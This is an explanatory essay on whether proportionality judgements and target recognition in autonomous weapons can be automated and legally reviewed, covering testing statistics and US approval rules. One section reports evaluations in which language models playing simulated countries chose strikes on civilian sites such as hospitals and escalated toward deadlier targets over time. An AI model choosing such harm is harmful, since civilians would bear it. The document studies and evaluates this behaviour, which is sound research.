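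## Proportionality as a calculation and as a human judgement

In Wood's hypothetical case of the command centre in a city, the target was important enough to justify up to twenty civilian deaths. Real commanders have no such number to consult, because the proportionality rule does not specify how much civilian harm a given military advantage can justify.

Proportionality is harder to automate than target recognition. There is a right answer to whether a vehicle is a tank, so engineers can label thousands of pictures and count a classifier's mistakes. Nobody can label attacks as proportionate with the same confidence. Harm consists of deaths, injuries and wrecked buildings, while advantage consists of things like ground gained or an enemy plan disrupted, and the two have no common unit. Advantage also depends on the wider plan. Destroying one of three bridges may achieve nothing unless the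 attacker destroys the other two, and footage of the first bridge cannot show whether anyone intends to. According to *Reflections on "Incidental Harm"* (2018), there is agreement that the advantage to be weighed is neither that of a single strike nor that of the whole campaign, but this does not settle which scale between them to use.

### What armies estimate before a strike

Armies already calculate one side of the comparison, the expected harm to civilians, through collateral damage estimation. Analysts predict what a particular strike would do to nearby civilians and buildings. The American method works in stages and stops once the risk is low enough. Analysts confirm what the target is, then draw a circle around the aim point to allow for the weapon's blast, fragments and usual aiming error. If there are homes or hospitals inside the circle, they look for a way to shrink it, such as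 a smaller bomb or a fuse that delays the explosion until the bomb is underground. They estimate casualties only if civilians are still at risk.

The arithmetic is simple. Suppose a house of 200 square metres stands inside the circle, houses in the district hold three people per 100 square metres at night, and the bomb would kill half of those inside. The estimate is 2 × 3 × 0.5 = 3 deaths. (These figures are invented.)

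In *Model of a military autonomous device following International Humanitarian Law*, Zurek, Kwik and van Engers (2023) note that advanced estimation technology has predicted harm very accurately in planned attacks. But it cannot count people the analysts do not know about, such as a family driving past, or predict what happens if the target turns out to be full of ammunition. A blast calculation also leaves out patients who die because the strike cut off a hospital's electricity, although Zurek and colleagues include foreseeable indirect effects in the harm to be weighed.

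An estimate that a strike will kill three civilians does not show whether those deaths would be excessive. Armies often set a casualty figure above which a more senior person must approve the strike. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) cites a report that in Afghanistan in 2008, an urban strike with an expected toll of 35 could need approval from someone as senior as the Secretary of Defense. Such a limit determines who makes the decision, but a strike expected to kill two people might still be unlawful if the target hardly mattered, and one expected to kill forty might be lawful.

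### Arkin's ethical governor

In 2009 Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, and two colleagues demonstrated a program that tried to handle both sides. They called it an "ethical governor", after the device that stops a steam engine from running too fast. It stands between the software that proposes an attack and the hardware that would carry it out. The team tested it in a simulation, on a drone whose control software proposed attacking every enemy unit it identified. The governor then worked through four steps:

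1. It turned sensor data and mission information into simple statements, such as "the target is inside the permitted zone" or "the target is near a cultural landmark".
2. It checked these against a list of prohibitions taken from the laws of war and the mission's own rules. If any prohibition applied, it blocked the attack and reported why.
3. It checked whether the mission required an attack on this kind of target, for example through an order to engage enemy convoys. If not, it blocked the attack.
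4. It searched for the least harmful way to attack. Starting with the most effective weapon, it tried different release positions, discarded those that broke a prohibition, and kept the one with the least expected harm. If that was still too much for the target's importance, it tried a less effective weapon. If it ran out of weapons, there was no attack.

In one demonstration, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral. The program classified the cemetery as a cultural landmark, so it blocked the attack at the second step. This was stricter than the law, which does not protect soldiers merely for being in a cemetery. In another demonstration, a convoy was close to a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a taxi. The program found a release position from which a 500-pound bomb would spare both buildings but might kill the people in the taxi.

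Arkin's system allowed the risk to the taxi because the convoy was at level 2 of five levels of military necessity, and the system's lookup table permitted low collateral damage at that level. The table permitted no collateral damage at level 1, medium damage at levels 3 and 4, and high damage at level 5. Arkin's team said the values were purely hypothetical.

The prohibitions are the more convincing part of the design, because a computer with a good map can check whether a target is near a hospital. The table leaves out the hard part of proportionality, because someone had already decided that the convoy was worth a 2 and that a 2 justified a low level of civilian harm. The program only combined the two decisions. At level 5, no amount of civilian harm on the scale counts as excessive, although the law has no such exemption for very important targets. The design also assumes that the drone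 can identify its targets and reliably measure the certainty of its identifications.

The US Army Research Office supported the project. Arkin later told the science writer Paul Hyman that he did not know whether the Department of Defense intended to use the architecture.

### A ratio with an unknown constant

Zurek and colleagues built their model around the steps NATO commanders follow when choosing targets. It considers many possible attacks, each a combination of a target, a weapon and a way of delivering it. A first filter removes attacks aimed at civilians or other protected targets. For each remaining attack, the model lists the results that have a reasonable chance of happening and scores each one for military advantage and for its effect on civilians. It then multiplies each score by the probability of that result and adds the products up:

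expected score = Σ (probability of a result × score of that result)

If *A* is the expected advantage and *H* the expected civilian harm, an attack passes the proportionality test when *A*/*H* is at least *p*, a constant that marks the boundary between excessive and acceptable harm. Further tests rule out attacks that use forbidden weapons, attacks that would not achieve the commander's goals, and attacks for which another target offers comparable advantage with less harm to civilians.

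An expected death toll is an average, so a toll of three could mean that three people will almost certainly die, or that there is a 3 per cent chance of killing a hundred. If harm is scored by the number of deaths, the formula treats these two attacks alike. But if the programmer has set the model to ignore results less likely than 5 per cent, it will calculate an expected toll of zero for the second attack.

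Another test allows only the attack with the highest ratio of advantage to harm. Taken literally, this could rule out a proportionate attack on a headquarters because an attack on a less important target had a better ratio. The Protocol requires a choice between targets only when they offer a similar advantage.

These problems look fixable. Scoring advantage and harm is harder. Zurek and colleagues say this is the main difficulty, and that comparing the two afterwards is straightforward. They suggest either writing a formula for each score or training a model on examples that people have rated. Both methods rely on human valuations, and the model does not supply a value for *p*.

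### One bridge, judged twice

Suppose the house from the earlier calculation stands beside a bridge. On Monday night, an enemy armoured brigade is about to cross the bridge to reach the front. By Wednesday night the brigade has crossed, and only a few army supply lorries still use the bridge. It is still a military objective, but a much less valuable one. The strike, the house and the estimate of three deaths have not changed.

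| Input | Monday | Wednesday | Where it comes from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weapon effects | same | same | A machine can store them. |
| Expected civilian deaths | 3 | 3 | A machine can calculate them from maps, sensors and population data, and update them if people move. |
| Military advantage (invented scale) | 60 | 6 | A person who knows the plan must set it and revise it. |
| Minimum ratio *p* (invented) | 5 | 5 | A person must choose it. |
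| Advantage ÷ harm | 20 | 2 | A machine can calculate it. |
| Result | passes | fails | |

Arkin's table would give a similar result. If three deaths counted as medium damage, the strike would be allowed while the bridge was rated level 4 and forbidden once someone had lowered the rating to level 2. In both systems, a machine still using Monday's value on Wednesday would approve the strike without making any error in its calculations.

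Software could do some of the updating. A planner might enter "60 until the brigade crosses", and a drone might detect the tanks crossing. But the bridge could also lose its value as a target because the attacker's own general had decided to advance across it and now wanted it intact, and a drone would detect no change at the bridge. Designers could make every valuation expire after a few hours, so that a missing update would block the strike.

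The constant matters as much as the valuation. With *p* at 1 both strikes pass, and with *p* at 25 both fail.

### How far experts agree

An obvious way to find *p* is to ask people who know the law or have commanded troops. *Unreliable Protection* (De Wijze, Statman and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment on how consistently such people apply the rule. *The Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime* (Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel, 2019), a Hebrew report on the same experiment, gives the detailed figures. The participants were 289 academics from 11 countries who had published on the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 members of the American public.

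Each participant read about an attack on an enemy's main headquarters and another on a fairly small air base. The descriptions made clear that the attacker could not gain the same advantage with fewer deaths. Participants who considered the target legitimate could allow the attack only if no civilians would die, allow it for almost any number of civilian deaths, name a maximum number, or say that they could not answer. The table covers those who named a number.

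| Group | Headquarters: median | Headquarters: middle half of answers | Air base: median | Air base: middle half of answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Academics | 125 | 50–500 | 50 | 15–100 |
| Officers | 50 | 30–200 | 50 | 20–100 |
| Public | 47.5 | 10–100 | 40 | 12–100 |

For the headquarters, a quarter of these academics would have accepted no more than 50 deaths, and another quarter would have accepted 500 or more. Wood's figure of twenty is below the middle half of answers from both expert groups. A few very large answers pulled the academics' mean up to 2,027. Under the plan to train a model on human ratings, a standard regression would learn to predict the mean, which here was about sixteen times the median.

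Statman and colleagues counted a group as reasonably consistent if the range of the middle half of its answers was no greater than its median answer. They split the academics and officers by nationality, and none of the four groups met this standard. On the headquarters, non-American academics came closest, with a range 1.15 times the median, and American officers were furthest away, at 5.43 times. Americans tended to name higher numbers and to disagree more among themselves. Academic discipline and combat experience made no real difference.

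The experts did seem to understand the rule. Most avoided the two extreme answers, and on average they allowed more deaths for the headquarters than for the air base, which the public did not reliably do. But irrelevant details, such as an earlier question that mentioned 30 deaths, also swayed the academics, though the study found no such effect among officers. *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine*, an earlier experiment on targeted killings, found that the judgements of 331 lawyers and legal academics followed the relevant facts but also correlated with their ideology.

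In the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan, one of the researchers, describes the missing number as a coefficient that would convert military value into permitted deaths, which is essentially Zurek's *p*. The researchers had hoped experts would help them find it, "but they couldn't".

The experiment may exaggerate how much real commanders disagree. Participants had only a short description, with no intelligence staff, legal adviser or campaign plan. The law professor Mordechai Kremnitzer, commenting on the findings in the Hebrew report, attributes part of the spread in their answers to different guesses about how much the attack would achieve. Officers working from the same plan might agree more. Outsiders can hardly check this, because governments usually classify their proportionality assessments.

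### Language models choosing targets

Armed forces are also considering language models as planning assistants, so researchers have begun to test how these models choose targets. Drinkall ran 90 simulated air conflicts, 30 each with OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini-2.5 and Meta's LLaMA-3.1. In every run, one model played all six fictional countries for 14 turns. Each country chose three actions per turn from a list of 30 options. Half of the options were strikes, with five on military targets, five on dual-use sites such as bridges and power stations, and five on civilian sites such as hospitals and refugee camps.

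Drinkall gave each dual-use and civilian target a simulated death toll, averaged from three real attacks. The tolls ranged from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential city.

| Model | Runs with any civilian strike | Civilian strikes per run (95% interval) | Dual-use strikes per run | Average toll per dual-use or civilian strike, turns 1–4 → turns 10–14 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA-3.1 | about 67% | 3.47 (2.03–4.91) | 17.43 | 24.9 → 37.4 |
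| GPT-4o | about 33% | 1.50 (0.41–2.59) | 16.83 | 13.4 → 22.0 |
| Gemini-2.5 | about 17% | 0.90 (0.11–1.69) | 14.77 | 12.5 → 23.3 |

LLaMA clearly chose more civilian strikes than Gemini, but the gap between GPT-4o and Gemini could be due to chance. All three models chose more harmful strikes as the conflict went on. The number of civilian strikes differed little between scenarios set in the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

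These results are evidence about distinction more than proportionality. The benchmark puts no value on destroying a target, so it cannot show whether five deaths at a bridge would be excessive. It also assigns no civilian toll to strikes on military targets, so it leaves out the standard proportionality case of a military target with civilians nearby. Drinkall acknowledges that having so many strikes on the list may have encouraged aggression, and that there were no human players for comparison. Newer models have since replaced all three of those tested.

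*The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes a more reassuring experiment, in which Mavi, Găitan and Coronado gave eight language models 322 requests designed to elicit violations of IHL, such as advice on targeting civilians. Most models refused more than 90 per cent of the time. GPT-4o refused more than 98 per cent of the time, but it chose civilian strikes in about a third of Drinkall's runs.

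The two results may differ partly because a request for help with a war crime is easier to recognise than a bad option in a long menu. They are also measured differently. In each run, six countries take three actions per turn for 14 turns, which makes 252 choices, so GPT-4o's 1.5 civilian strikes are about 0.6 per cent of its choices. Even a low error rate per decision can produce frequent violations over a campaign.

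*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing proportionality itself. It gave nine models 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945, with names and places disguised. Some scenarios involved human shields, protected buildings or a proportionality judgement. The study measured how often each model recommended something lawful and how often it named the legal constraints that applied. The best closed models generally recommended lawful actions, but small models designed for equipment in the field recommended unlawful ones in nearly 70 per cent of cases. Asking models to reason explicitly before answering reduced violations. Compressing models to fit on smaller hardware, or withholding information from them, made them perform much worse.

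Two experts in military law annotated each scenario, which is a reasonable way to mark an answer about bombing a hospital. But if the disagreement that De Wijze and colleagues found is typical, another pair might well have produced a different answer key on proportionality, and a high score would show only that a model agreed with the particular experts who wrote the key.

### Matching a reasonable commander

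Supporters of automation can reply that the law allows a range of answers rather than requiring a single correct number. As Zurek and colleagues explain, the test is what value a reasonable attacker would give to the advantage and the harm in the circumstances, and equally reasonable commanders may disagree about the same strike. A machine whose decisions fell within that range would meet the standard the law sets for a person. Because human experts have no consensus, it would be unfair to reject software for departing from one.

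But the range is so wide that falling within it proves little. A program that allowed 30 deaths at the headquarters and one that allowed 200 would both be within the middle half of the officers' answers. Also, a permissive officer decides only some of an army's strikes, whereas a permissive value of *p*, once installed, would affect every strike the software assesses.

A reasonable commander also does more than compare two quantities. Amichai Cohen, another law professor who comments in the Hebrew report, argues that the rule protects civilians mainly through the duties surrounding the decision, such as gathering intelligence, planning to reduce harm and investigating afterwards. He says that international courts have never convicted anyone solely because the civilian toll was excessive, and that in the few convictions for disproportionate attacks, the accused had also failed to take precautions.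 *In Bello Proportionality*, a philosophical response to the experiment, doubts that experts can give practical guidance on numbers and turns instead to virtue ethics. Virtue ethics would be hard to apply to software because it is concerned with the character of the person deciding.

The reply is therefore more persuasive about *p* than about the valuations. In the bridge example, most commanders might accept the machine's *p*, but no reasonable commander would keep using Monday's valuation after learning that the brigade had crossed. The case for using software only to veto extreme attacks is stronger, because Statman and colleagues think experts can reliably recognise plainly excessive harm. A commander would still have to judge less extreme attacks, and even the veto would need an up-to-date estimate of the target's value.

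## How much testing can prove, and what a legal review can conclude

Engineers can at least count how often a system mistakes a lorry for a rocket launcher. Commanders need such counts to decide where they may use a weapon, and so do the lawyers who review it. The counts are easy to misread. A system with excellent test scores can still raise mostly false alarms in the field, and a long run of faultless trials rules out less than most people would guess. (The figures in the worked examples below are invented.)

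### Why most alarms can be wrong

Suppose a drone's software examines 10,000 vehicles, 20 of which are enemy rocket launchers. Its detection rate is the share of the launchers that it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of the other vehicles that it flags. An operator looking at an alarm needs to know the precision, which is the share of alarms that are correct. Precision depends on how rare launchers are as well as on the software.

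| | False-positive rate of 1% | False-positive rate of 0.01% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Launchers flagged (95% of 20) | 19 | 19 |
| Other vehicles flagged (out of 9,980) | about 100 | about 1 |
| Share of alarms that are correct | 16% | 95% |

With a false-positive rate of 1 per cent, about five alarms in six are wrong. Detecting more launchers would hardly help, because there are 499 harmless vehicles for every launcher. Even if the software found all 20 launchers, only 17 per cent of its alarms would be correct. For half the alarms to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to 0.19 per cent, roughly the proportion of launchers among the vehicles.

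The problem does not show up in overall accuracy, the share of all vehicles that a system labels correctly. The software with the 1 per cent false-positive rate labels 99.0 per cent of the vehicles correctly, but a program that never flagged anything would score higher, at 99.8 per cent.

The share of correct alarms also changes during a campaign. If the attacker destroys 15 of the launchers, only about 4.5 per cent of the alarms on the remaining vehicles will be correct, even though the software is the same.

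Software like this can still help analysts by cutting 10,000 vehicles down to about 119, provided they have time to examine each one and they catch the errors. An autonomous weapon that attacked every vehicle it flagged would hit about 100 harmless ones.

### Choosing the firing threshold

Most classifiers give each object a score, and someone chooses the threshold score at which the system raises an alarm or fires. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but makes the system miss more real targets. The next table assumes that the scores of launchers and of harmless vehicles form two overlapping bell curves of equal width, placed so that one threshold gives the 95 per cent detection rate and 1 per cent false-positive rate used above. The last column is for a vehicle whose score just reaches the threshold.

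| False-positive rate | Launchers found (of 20) | Harmless vehicles flagged | Share of alarms correct | Chance that a borderline alarm is correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 19.8 | 499 | 4% | 0.05% |
| 1% | 19.0 | 100 | 16% | 0.8% |
| 0.1% | 16.2 | 10 | 62% | 14% |
| 0.01% | 12.0 | 1 | 92% | 66% |

Lowering the false-positive rate to 0.01 per cent this way means missing eight out of 20 launchers. To reach that rate and still find 19 launchers, the army would need a better sensor or a better classifier.

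The last column matters for legal standards of certainty such as Norway's "more likely than not". If that standard applies to each target separately, as it presumably does, a setting at which 62 per cent of alarms are correct fails it, because a vehicle that barely reaches the threshold has only a 14 per cent chance of being a launcher. The 62 per cent figure is higher because it averages over all alarms, including those for launchers with very high scores.

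The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error would do, so it can be lower for a warship far from civilian traffic than for a weapon that targets vehicles near a town. Engineers can draw up the table of thresholds, but choosing one is a military and legal decision.

### What a faultless test proves

A false-positive rate of 0.01 per cent is hard to demonstrate. Suppose a weapon goes through *n* independent trials without failing. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a run is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians commonly reject any failure rate that would have produced the run less than 5 per cent of the time. The highest rate that survives is the 95 per cent upper bound:

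(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

| Faultless trials | Highest failure rate still plausible |
| --- | --- |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

(For very small tests 3/*n* is a little too high, so the table gives the exact figure for ten trials.) A programme may be able to afford only ten live firings of an expensive missile, and even if all ten succeed, the missile could still fail one time in four. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 faultless trials. If one trial fails, the testers need about 47,000 in total to show the same thing. If engineers then change the software to fix the fault, the count should, strictly speaking, start again, because the earlier trials tested a different program.

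A classifier can label 30,000 pictures in minutes, but they count as 30,000 trials only if they are independent. Suppose the pictures come from 300 flights, with 100 from each, and fog or a bad camera angle tends to spoil a whole flight. The test is then worth closer to 300 trials than 30,000, and it supports only the claim that the failure rate is below about 1 in 100.

The trials also have to resemble conditions in the war. For example, a weapon might be tested without any snow and then used in a campaign where 2 per cent of encounters happen in snow. If it gets a tenth of those wrong, errors in snow alone produce an overall error rate of 1 in 500, twenty times the limit that the test seemed to establish. An enemy with decoys will look for such gaps in the testing.

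This arithmetic leaves out what engineers often know about how a weapon works inside. They can calculate the force needed to break a safety catch, or prove that a short program never sends the firing command without two separate inputs. Such arguments can justify far more confidence than a few hundred trials, but they work best for interlocks and rule-based fire control. Confidence in a machine-learning classifier has to come mostly from trials.

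### From one weapon to a thousand

Suppose a weapon discharges unintentionally once per million operating hours on average. Running continuously, it would do so about once every 114 years. An army that runs 1,000 of these weapons for 1,000 hours each accumulates a million operating hours and should expect one unintentional discharge. The chance of at least one is 1 − e⁻¹, or about 63 per cent.

To get that chance below 1 per cent, the army would need a rate of about one discharge per 100 million hours. Proving this by testing alone would take 300 million hours without an accidental discharge, or 34 years for 1,000 weapons running day and night. No programme will do that, so claims about very rare discharges have to rely on engineering arguments. Governments should still care more about the figure for the fleet than for one weapon, because one missile could start a crisis.

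The 63 per cent figure assumes that the weapons fail independently. That is roughly true of worn switches, but copies of the same software share the same flaws. A bad map update or an unusual radar signal could therefore make every weapon that encounters it fire within the same hour.

Imagine two fleets of 1,000 weapons that both average one unintended discharge a year. Where faults are independent, most years bring none, one or two. Where the weapons share a flaw, there might be a 1 in 1,000 chance each year that all of them fire together. The fleet with the shared flaw would probably go for decades without an accident, so its clean record would be almost worthless as evidence. If the flaw did show itself, a rival would have good reason to doubt that a thousand simultaneous launches were accidental. (Shared software does have one advantage, which is that engineers who find the flaw in time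 can correct every copy.)

### When a second check helps

One way to reduce false alarms is to require a second system to agree before the weapon fires. Suppose an infrared classifier and a radar classifier each wrongly flag 1 per cent of harmless vehicles. If their errors are unrelated, both will flag only 0.01 per cent of harmless vehicles, which puts about one of the 9,980 in danger instead of 100. The weapon will also miss more launchers. If each classifier independently detects 95 per cent of them, both will detect about 90 per cent, or 18 out of 20 instead of 19.

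Everything depends on whether the errors really are unrelated:

chance that both err = chance that A errs × chance that B errs when A has erred

If the radar classifier repeats half of the infrared classifier's mistakes, both wrongly flag about 50 harmless vehicles, and only about 27 per cent of their joint alarms are correct. Two neural networks trained on the same photographs will probably repeat many of each other's mistakes. An officer who sees the software's label and then looks at the same blurred picture is not a fully independent check either.

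The same reasoning applies to unintended discharges. If two interlocks each fail once in 1,000 firing signals, and their failures are independent, both will fail together about once in a million signals. But if a power surge disables both once in 10,000 signals, the weapon's failure rate is about 1 in 10,000, and a third interlock on the same circuit would hardly improve it. A useful extra check fails for different reasons than the existing ones, which usually means that it uses different information. For the launcher, that might be a call to a patrol that can see the farmyard.

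### What a legal review asks

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a legal review whenever a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon. Each state reviews its own weapons, no international body checks the result, and the article does not require states to publish it. Outsiders know of only a few states that regularly conduct reviews, and secrecy makes any count unreliable. The ICRC considers reviews critical even for states that have not joined the Protocol.

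Government lawyers typically conduct the review, and engineers explain the tests to them. The lawyers ask whether a treaty bans or restricts this type of weapon, as the 1997 treaty bans anti-personnel mines, whether the weapon would cause unnecessary suffering, and whether it is indiscriminate by nature. For an autonomous weapon, the hardest question is usually whether commanders could use it lawfully in the circumstances they expect, and with what limits.

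The ICRC says that a reviewer cannot answer this unless the weapon is understandable, predictable and explainable. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021), of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, reach a similar view in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*. They add that investigators must be able to trace a weapon's effects to the people responsible, because otherwise nobody could establish who had broken the law.

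For the launcher-hunting drone, a reviewer would want to see at least these results:

- detection and false-positive rates for each kind of object
- the number of trials, and how many separate flights or sites they came from
- the weather, terrain and enemy countermeasures that the tests covered, and those they left out
- what the drone does when it loses its data link or reaches the edge of its area
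- the mix of vehicles that planners expect where they mean to use it

The breakdown by object matters because an average can hide frequent errors on rare objects. If 20 of the 9,980 harmless vehicles were ambulances and the drone flagged half of them, those errors would add only 0.1 percentage points to its false-positive rate.

With such results, a reviewer could approve the drone for open desert where hardly any civilians drive, but require an operator to confirm every target in the district with 10,000 vehicles. No reviewer can approve individual attacks, though, because proportionality depends on who is near the target that day and what destroying it would achieve. The ICRC calls robust reviews essential but insufficient, partly because states disagree about what existing law requires of these weapons, and a reviewer can only apply the law as the government interprets it.

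A review can also go out of date. According to the ICRC, a state must hold a new one whenever a modification changes how the weapon functions or what effects it has. This includes changes from machine learning that affect how the weapon selects or engages targets. The rule is sensible because retraining can change millions of a model's internal settings at once, so a retrained model may make fewer mistakes overall and yet start flagging buses as targets.

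Reviewing every small update can also do harm, because soldiers go on using the old version, with whatever fault the update was meant to fix, while the lawyers wait for test results. As a compromise, engineers could rerun a large, fixed set of recorded cases after every update and send the weapon back to the lawyers if the error rate rises for any protected kind of object. A change in the weapon's targets or surroundings should also reopen the review. The engineers would have to keep the recorded cases out of the training data, or the model could pass by having memorised them.

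### American approval rules

In the United States, the most sensitive autonomous weapons need a legal review and approval from three senior officials at two stages. The Department of Defense directive on autonomy sets out what the officials must verify.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who approves | Under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman |
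| Human judgement | The design allows for it. | Demonstrations have shown that operators can exercise it. |
| Testing | There are plans for realistic tests that include enemy action. | Tests have assessed reliability under such conditions and shown that engineers can correct bad behaviour quickly. |
| Monitoring | not listed | Someone watches for changes in surroundings, data and use that could cause failures. |
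| Law | preliminary review | full review |

Semi-autonomous weapons do not need these approvals. Neither do operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, as long as they select only objects, not people, as targets. The ship's gun therefore needs no senior approval, though the rules on testing and legal review still apply to it. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Outsiders cannot tell how often these exemptions and waivers are used. Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to discuss which weapons had gone through the process, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

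The directive requires tests that give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as expected against an enemy who adapts. It sets no maximum error rate or number of trials, so a programme manager could claim "sufficient confidence" after 30 trials or after 30,000. It leaves minimum thresholds of risk and reliability to the under secretary for research and engineering. The standard is supposed to rise with the harm that an unintended engagement could do, and some flexibility is reasonable because that harm varies so much from place to place.

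If engineers change a weapon's software after it has passed its initial operational tests, they must test it again to check that critical safety features still work. The weapon needs new senior approval only if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. A retrained classifier used to find the same launchers in the same district might still be covered by the earlier approval. The directive separately requires a legal review when a service intends to modify a weapon, which is closer to the ICRC's position.

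These rules date from January 2023, and the update required by the presidential memorandum of June 2026 is now three months overdue. After that update, the department must review the directive every year, according to *Defining Autonomy* from CSIS, a Washington think tank. The memorandum also requires AI for national security to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable" and calls for tests of its security and reliability, according to Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI And Streamline Procurement*. A week after the memorandum appeared, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth about the risks of a rapid rewrite and asked how the department would reduce them if the new text shortened testing or limited human judgement (Gallego, 2026).

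Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reported that a proposal in the House version of the annual defence bill would make the Pentagon write or revise guidelines for software that only recommends targets, most of which the directive does not cover.

### Fewer testers and faster approvals

The directive gives a large role to the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office Congress created in 1983 after failures that included the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun. The office oversees standards for realistic testing of autonomous weapons, sets requirements for the data that programmes must collect after fielding, and approves the test plans of major programmes. It is independent of the people building the weapon, so it provides a second check whose mistakes are likely to have different causes from theirs.

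In May 2025 Hegseth ordered cuts that would reduce this office's staff from 94 to 46, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). He argued in the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) that the office had redundant and non-essential functions that slowed the delivery of weapons.

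The Government Accountability Office (GAO) has since audited the result. Senator Elizabeth Warren and other members of the armed services committees quoted its findings in a letter to Hegseth, which the Office of Senator Warren (2026) published:

| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Authorised civilian posts | 126 | 30 |
| Weapons programmes under the office's oversight | 265 | 173 |

(The post count covers only authorised civilian jobs, so it differs from the count of staff.) GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) attributes the shorter oversight list to several factors, not only the cuts. But the remaining staff told the auditors that they had taken on more programmes, or programmes in fields they did not know well. For about two months they also had no access to the central store of test data, because the order had ended the contract of the institute that ran it. GAO concluded that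 the cuts raised the risk of soldiers receiving weapons with undocumented shortfalls.

GAO was also concerned that the armed services might be using faster purchasing routes to avoid operational testing. In February 2026 the test office oversaw only 15 of about 110 programmes on one such route. By 31 July the department had taken the office's unclassified annual reports off its website, which leaves outsiders with less evidence about testing and its oversight. The directive's testing rules apply whichever route a programme takes and whether or not the office oversees it. The cuts did not change those rules, but fewer independent people could now notice when a programme breaks them.

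The Pentagon's central AI office is responsible for issuing guidance on how to test AI in weapons. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* records that in August 2025 the department moved the office down a level, so that it reports to the under secretary for research and engineering instead of the deputy secretary. The office's division for responsible AI had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026. Two months later, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's plan for responsible AI were still incomplete, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). In GAO's survey of ten AI projects, four officials said their project's requirements did not match the department's principles for responsible AI. The official who directed the review told KJZZ that these principles come from a memo and do not have the force of a department instruction.

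The Pentagon is speeding up approvals for weapons that shoot down drones, also called unmanned aircraft systems (UAS). A memo that Hegseth signed on 28 September 2026 generally allows ten days for a legal review once the lawyers have the information they need. Officials must explain any refusal in writing, and they must grant interim, conditional or time-limited approval when testing suggests that the risk is low or manageable. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* adds that approvers must use test results from other services or agencies when commanders face the same threat. Hegseth issued a corrected copy of the memo in November (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*).

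Delay can also kill people if a base has no defence when hostile drones arrive. The memo also has safeguards. It leaves the rules on operational use unchanged, according to the St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, a reprint of the official announcement. A service may skip a repeat safety review only for the same system, configuration and use, and only if no material change has created a new risk.

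Reusing test results is harder to justify when the threat is the same but the setting is different. Suppose a counter-drone system wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless aircraft. It would raise a false alarm about every 50 days at a desert base where two friendly aircraft pass each day, but five times a day near an airport with 500 daily flights. Interim approvals are also harder to justify if they rest on short tests, because even 30 faultless trials cannot rule out an error rate of 9 per cent.

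## Laboratory tests and military trials of target recognition

The error rates in the worked examples above were invented. Measured rates come from laboratory experiments and military trials. In the experiments, researchers use public collections of images and can change one condition while keeping the rest the same. Armed forces run trials with real sensors and equipment, but they usually publish only one or two figures, or none. The experiments are therefore better evidence of why recognition fails than of how often it fails in a weapon in service.

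### From a picture to a label and a score

A recognition model receives an image as a grid of numbers. In a photograph, the numbers give the brightness of each pixel, while in a radar picture they record how strongly each patch of ground reflected the radar's pulses. The model puts the grid through many layers of arithmetic. Early layers typically respond to simple patterns such as edges, and later ones to combinations of them, such as a row of wheels. The last layer gives a raw score to every label on the model's list. During training, software adjusts the model's internal settings until the correct label tends to get the highest score.

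Most classifiers then turn the raw scores into percentages with a formula called softmax:

confidence in a label = e^(its raw score) ÷ sum of e^(raw score) over all labels

Suppose a model has only three labels and scores a picture 6 for "rocket launcher", 3 for "lorry" and 1 for "bus". Softmax converts these scores to 94.6, 4.7 and 0.6 per cent, so the operator sees "rocket launcher, 94.6%".

The three figures add up to 100, as probabilities would, whatever is in the picture. If it showed a combine harvester, the model would still divide 100 per cent among launcher, lorry and bus. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, for example about 90 per cent of the time when its confidence is 90 per cent. The formula does not guarantee this. *The Paired Thermal Channel Is Two Orthogonal Axes* (2026) summarises work by Guo and colleagues, who concluded that deep neural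 networks are systematically overconfident. Detectors, which have to find objects as well as label them, are harder to calibrate because their confidence also depends on how well they have located the object.

The simplest correction, temperature scaling, divides all the raw scores by the same number before applying softmax. In the example, dividing by 2 cuts the confidence in "rocket launcher" from 94.7 to 76.6 per cent but leaves the label unchanged. Engineers choose the divisor using pictures whose correct labels they know, so the correction is reliable only for similar pictures.

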